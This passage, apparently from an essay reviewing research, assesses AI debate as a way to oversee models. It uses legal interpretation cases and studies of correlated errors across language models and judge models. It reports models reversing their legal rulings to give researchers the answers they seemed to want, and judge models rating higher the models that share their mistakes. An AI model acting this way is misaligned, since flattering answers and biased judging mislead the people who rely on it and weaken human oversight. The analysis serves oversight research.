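Suttle and Lillis then had each advocate, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, argue against itself before four judges, giving only one side the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one result was statistically significant on its own, but Suttle and Lillis calculate a probability of just 0.0039 that all eight would favor the summary by chance. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they involve only two advocates and the same fifteen cases, so the evidence is weaker than that. Even so, the results suggest that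 legal substance affects who wins, especially for GPT-4o, which gained more from the summary.

Their comparison of countries is harder to interpret. They assumed that models know American law best and Irish law least. In most comparisons, judges were most persuadable on American cases, less so on English ones, and least on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge who knows the law is better at recognising a strong legal argument, so this result too suggests that substance matters. But they had also proposed that a judge who knows the law might be harder to persuade, because it can rely on its own knowledge. These hypotheses predict opposite results, so one of them would have fit either outcome. Each country also contributed only five cases, and the American ones may have left more room for good advocacy.

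The researchers also asked which kinds of argument won. A model labelled each advocate's main argument as being about the text, the law's purpose, precedent or the wider legal system. Judges sided more often with advocates who relied mainly on the text than with those who relied mainly on purpose. GPT-5.1 relied on purpose less than the other advocates did, which may partly explain its success. However, advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, in which case the weak position would explain both the choice of argument and the loss. The labels were also rough, since the model's label for the main argument matched the researchers' own only half the time.

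Even if the preference for text is real, it may not be a fault, because lawyers disagree about how much a law's purpose should count compared with its words. Two judges could ignore speaking order and style and still decide cases differently because one gave purpose more weight. An experimenter could measure the preference and still not know which judge to use.

The number of arguments also mattered to some judges. All four configurations of the Qwen models sided more often with the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro sided more often with the one who made fewer. A debater might therefore learn to add arguments if trained before a Qwen judge, and the same debater might learn to leave some out if trained before Gemini 3 Pro, though neither habit has much to do with which reading of a statute is better.

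### When the experts disagree

Without an answer key, the natural way to check an AI judge is to ask lawyers whether it chooses good arguments. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same party, and the graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge.

The two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, or 56%, when guessing would have produced agreement on about half. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116. Both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the AI judges did, though only one graduate did so by a statistically significant margin. The AI judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but one graduate liked Gemini 3 Pro's arguments least and the other liked Claude Sonnet 4.5's least.

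The AI judges may therefore have been responding to something that neither graduate cared about. But because the two graduates barely agree, it is hard to say what would count as matching the experts. An AI judge that always agreed with one graduate would still disagree with the other on 80 pairs.

More experienced lawyers might agree more often, but they would still be answering a question about persuasion, and an argument can be likely to persuade a court without supporting the better reading. Suttle and Lillis did not assess whether the AI judges decided the cases well, and they had no human judges to compare them with, which makes the results harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the strongest advocate over the weakest 67% of the time. That would look impressively independent if experienced judges did so 80% of the time, but too easily swayed if they did so 55% of the time. Suttle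 and Lillis do not think there is a correct figure. They say that how much persuadability is too much is a political question about what people expect from courts.

### Counterarguments and the choice of method

Legal questions also leave room for disagreement about how to interpret a text. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two constitutional questions that the US Supreme Court had recently considered. One was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable are unconstitutional. The other was whether to overrule a precedent that let universities consider race in admissions.

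They asked each question in four ways. In one version, they named no method of interpretation. In another, they told the model to follow two liberal justices who had interpreted the Constitution in light of changing values. In the other two, they told it to use originalism, the view that the text means what the public understood it to mean when it became law. They gave no further details in one of these. In the other, they explained that the original meaning is often unclear, and that judges may then consider precedent, moral reasoning and other factors.

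The two models agreed every time, but their answers depended on the instructions. Both said the abortion bans were unconstitutional when they had no method to follow, when they followed the liberal justices, and when they had the longer account of originalism. With the shorter account, both said the bans were constitutional.

This differs from changing the speaking order, because an originalist and a liberal justice ought to reach different results in some cases. A model that answered identically under every method would be ignoring its instructions. The results show that whoever writes the instructions can decide the outcome. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment". If a court uses a model to avoid making a controversial choice, whoever writes the prompt still makes that choice, or the model makes it without anyone noticing.

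Coan and Surden next gave each model the standard arguments against its answer and asked it to reconsider. Both models reversed their answers in all eight cases. Coan and Surden say that any first-year law student could have produced these arguments, which had presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. They conclude that the models were giving the answers the researchers seemed to want.

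They describe the exercise as an illustration and not a robust experiment, and the prompt's wording probably contributed to the result. After a paragraph of arguments for one side, the prompt told the model to "rewrite your decision", which a model could easily interpret as a request for the opposite answer. The prompt also included no defence of the model's original view. In a debate, an opponent would have replied to each argument, and the tests by Suttle and Lillis suggest that some judges would then have been much less likely to change their decisions. Both models are also old, and some of the newer judges in those tests seldom changed their decisions even after a one-sided argument.

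A steadier judge would still need instructions, and in *Smith* an instruction about how much weight to give the neighbouring subsection could decide the case. The judge might then reach the same verdict in every run, regardless of who the advocates were or the order in which they spoke. An experimenter who looked only at the judge's consistency could not tell that the instruction had decided the case.

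## Errors that debaters and judge share

An AI judge can give the same verdict in every run because it repeats the same mistake, and the debaters may make that mistake too. AI debate relies on the debaters to bring up whatever the judge has missed. But if developers trained all three systems on similar texts or by similar methods, the systems may have a shared blind spot, which is an error or omission common to all three.

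### A missing reading, an undervalued argument and an undisputed premise

Sometimes nobody in the debate thinks of the right reading. Suppose that, before *Watson*, two AI debaters had argued about whether trading a gun for drugs counts as "using" the gun. One says that everyone in the trade uses it, and the other says that nobody does. If neither thinks of Souter's answer, that only the person who pays with the gun uses it, the judge can only choose between the other two readings. A reader of the transcript would have no reason to suspect an omission, because each debater has answered everything the other said. The original theorem excludes this problem by assuming that debaters never overlook a winning move.

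In other debates, a debater makes the right argument but the judge gives it too little weight. Smith's advocate might rely on the rule of lenity before a judge that has learned from its training texts to treat lenity as an afterthought. The theorems don't rule out this error, because they assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly. A careful reader could still find the neglected argument in the transcript of one debate, but it may be missing from transcripts after training, because a debater that loses whenever it cites lenity will learn to leave it out.

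Both debaters and the judge may also accept the same false premise. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on a question about job security whose answer depended on a 2024 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court. Only one model answered correctly, probably because the ruling was too recent for the others' training data. If such a ruling changed the law, two models unaware of it could argue at length about how the old rule applied to a particular worker, before a judge that was also unaware of it. Debate assumes that someone can recognise a false claim, but here the outdated rule would appear in the transcript as a point both sides accepted.

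### How much a second debater adds

Suppose each debater misses a decisive point in 20% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. More generally, if each misses it with probability q and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The correlation is 0 if one debater's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same points. With a correlation of 0.9, both miss the point in 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 18.4% of cases. One debater alone would miss it in 20%, so the second debater helps in only 1.6% of cases.

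| Correlation | Both debaters miss the point | Share of the first debater's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 8% |

Correlations as high as 0.9 do occur when a single model answers the same question repeatedly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models vote several times on which of two responses was better. On one set of questions, the correlation between errors in a model's repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A formula that treated the votes as independent typically mispredicted the majority's accuracy on these questions by about 8 percentage points, while one that allowed for the correlation was off by less than 1.

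Two copies of a model in a debate may share fewer errors than this, because they have opposing instructions, while the repeated votes all came from one prompt. These correlations also describe wrong verdicts. Failing to think of an argument is a different kind of mistake, and the correlation for it could be higher or lower.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average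 was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since any model may pick a well-written wrong option. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even after controlling for company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the difference. This trend is a problem for debate because researchers designed it to supervise increasingly capable systems.

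Similar mistakes also distort how one model judges another. Kim and colleagues graded models by whether their answers matched those of a judge model. The judge approved wrong answers when it had made the same mistake, and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Underrating is the more worrying problem for AI debate, where the debaters are supposed to be more capable than the judge. However, the models in this comparison had no chance to explain their answers, and a debater's explanation might have changed the judge's mind.

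Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, and after the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

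This suggests that when debaters come from different model families, the judge might favour whichever one makes mistakes similar to the judge's. Using two copies of the same model would avoid this bias. Goel and colleagues left tests of debate for later work.

### Why mixing model families was not enough

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Any two models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

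effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 models and ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

Mixing families failed because models' errors were almost as correlated between families (0.39 on average) as within the two families that had more than one model (about 0.44). The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, including 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

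*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe version of the problem, in which ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that errors would be more alike within a model family or prompt style than across them, but neither factor fully explained the overlap. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore made errors less correlated, but not independent. Yang and colleagues likewise found that juries of different models were less accurate than would be expected if they voted independently.

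Models of different kinds can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. The study collected 84 of Jev's most confident disagreements with the human labels. Three language models then rated the same items and gave the same answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed with Jev about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies agreed with Jev in 95% of verdicts. When the test was repeated with a second classifier's confident errors, the agreement rate was 87%, compared with 48% expected from independent errors.

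Rao and Callison-Burch could not determine the cause. The models may have had similar training data, and the second classifier's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out. Lawyers also read statutes using conventions that are not in the text, and several models that did not apply a convention could produce the same mistaken reading.

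Some of these "errors" were open to dispute. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and 62 of them were on items where the raters disagreed. In those cases the models were repeating one side of a human disagreement, as a panel of models might do with *Smith*.

Mixing families can still be useful. If the correlation of 0.39 applied to missed arguments, a second debater would catch about half of the first one's misses, compared with 8% at a correlation of 0.9. But all these measurements relied on an answer key or human labels to identify the errors, so extending them to contested readings is an inference.

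### Evidence from legal questions

The Colombian experiment is direct evidence about law, but only for questions with known answers. Manrique and colleagues gave the fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone.

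The models' knowledge varied by area of law, with an average accuracy of 81% in labour law but 71% in procedural and administrative law. These figures are for one country, and Suttle and Lillis only assumed that models know American law better than Irish law.

One of the five questions that all fifteen models missed was about when criminal law begins to protect a person's life. Manrique and colleagues classify the likely cause as "contested doctrine". The answer key nevertheless lists only one right answer, and it is unclear whether the models or the key should count as mistaken.

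Models may also favour whichever side won in court. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the majority and the dissent gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The models received the facts and the question, but neither opinion. They gave the majority's answer 90.9% of the time, with individual models ranging from 77% to 97%. Always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the majority 57% of the time.

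Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly remembered the rulings. The models might instead have found the majority's position more convincing, and only tests on cases decided after their training could show which explanation is right. Either would affect a debate about *Smith*. A judge that remembers O'Connor's victory may side with her for that reason, and Scalia's advocate may concede points that it would have contested in an unfamiliar case.

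There is much less evidence about preferences between interpretive methods. Zheng and colleagues found that the best models could label an opinion as relying on text or purpose about as consistently as law-trained annotators, but this doesn't show which method the models prefer. The success of text-based arguments in the persuadability experiment is only weak evidence of a preference. No study seems to have tested directly which method models use when nobody specifies one, or whether debaters and judges share a preference.

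Comparisons with ordinary readers are also indirect. On 51 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models disagreed with the majority of the 100 people. In about half of their mistakes on these pairs, the models saw a contradiction where most people saw none. The sentences were not from statutes, but the result suggests that models can share a way of reading that most people do not use.

Legal writing could produce another shared bias. *Prompting from the bench* suggests that when a model gives a plausible answer about ordinary meaning, it probably draws on what people say about language rather than on how they use it. For "uses a firearm", the training texts presumably include *Smith* and decades of commentary on it. If so, both debaters and the judge may have learned what lawyers say the phrase means and may treat that as ordinary usage.

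The way people ask the question can also hide other readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Judge Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". The paper argues that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. A second model trained on similar texts might give the same meaning, which would look like confirmation.

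An experimenter could test for missing arguments without deciding which reading is right. She could have two models debate cases decided after their training and count how many of the arguments in the published opinions they raised. If two models from different families raised only a few more of these arguments than two copies of one model did, mixing families would have added little. The test would not detect arguments that the judges who wrote the opinions had also missed.

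### Assigned sides and lone dissenters

Assigning opposite sides at least forces the debaters to look for arguments against the familiar answer. A second experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that this could help. They gave the models an unnamed judge's views on fourteen questions of legal philosophy, compiled from earlier opinions, and asked how that judge would decide. For dissenting judges, the models' accuracy rose from 9% to 41%, so a description of someone else's views can move a model away from the majority's answer. But the models were still wrong about most of the dissenters, and they only had to predict an answer, which is easier than arguing for it.

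Assigning debaters to opposing sides also doesn't prevent some omissions. In the debate about trading guns for drugs, Souter's distinction is not part of either side's case. A third debater could be assigned to propose another reading, but it would still have to think of one. A debater also has no reason to challenge a false premise unless it recognises that the premise is false and would do better without it. If both debaters believe that an outdated rule is in force, they will argue about how to apply it.

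A defender of debate could reply that one dissenter is enough, because in doubly-efficient debate one correct objection wins, however many systems would have accepted the mistake. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, and they conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. But fifteen people guessing independently among four options would do about as well, since at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

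A dissenter also has to persuade the judge. The majority vote failed whenever most of the models chose the wrong option, but a debater can quote an article of the Colombian code, and the judge can look it up. The judge would need the actual text, because only about half of the legal sources that the models cited in written answers were correct, and some did not exist. If the dispute is about how much an argument should count, the judge has nothing to look up, and a judge with the same leaning as the majority may reject the dissent. In the panel experiments by Carro and colleagues, models often abandoned right answers when copies of the same model disagreed with them.

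Debaters may also disagree least often when disagreement would be most useful. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so a debater that was confidently wrong in the same way would seldom have an opponent that disagreed.

Pairing a weaker model with a much stronger one might help more than pairing two strong ones. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judge models discuss which response was better, with up to three rounds of rebuttal. Accuracy rose by 24 to 32 percentage points in several pairs with a large gap in ability, but by at most 5 points when the models came from the same family or were both strong. These gains are unreliable because the program recorded an unreadable first answer as a vote for response A and kept no record of how often this happened. Even if the gains are real, the weaker models may have just adopted the stronger ones' answers, which would not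 help when the stronger model had missed a point.

### Human advocates and judges

People's mistakes seem to be less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. But the estimate uses labels drawn at random from everyone who answered each question. This treats people as interchangeable, so the estimate would not detect a group who regularly made the same mistakes.

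Lawyers could share errors because law students read many of the same cases and learn the same maxims of interpretation, and lower courts have to follow higher ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes textualism and originalism as the dominant methods on the US Supreme Court, with support from justices who otherwise disagree, although it acknowledges that dominance is hard to prove. In *Smith*, O'Connor and Scalia both began from ordinary meaning. If that was the wrong place to start, a debate between them would not have revealed it.

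Whether lawyers' shared leanings are a blind spot depends on what makes a reading correct. An advocate trained like the judges helps someone who wants to predict a court's decision. But on Dworkin's view, most of the profession could be wrong about a case, and a panel of experienced lawyers might then confirm the error.

A human judge can have blind spots and still be useful, as long as she notices things the AI debaters miss. A Colombian labour lawyer who had read the 2024 ruling would stop a debate based on older law, even if she shared every other assumption of her profession. To estimate how much human judges add in general, an experimenter would need to know how often lawyers and models miss the same points. Kohli's estimate does not provide this, because it compares people only with one another.

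It also matters whether the person is the judge or an advocate. A human judge can give proper weight to an argument that an AI judge would dismiss, and she can reject a premise she knows is false. But if neither debater mentions Souter's distinction, she has to think of it herself. A human advocate could introduce it, but only by doing some of the work that the AI debaters were supposed to do. The advocate would also struggle against an AI opponent that could cite hundreds of precedents no person had time to read.
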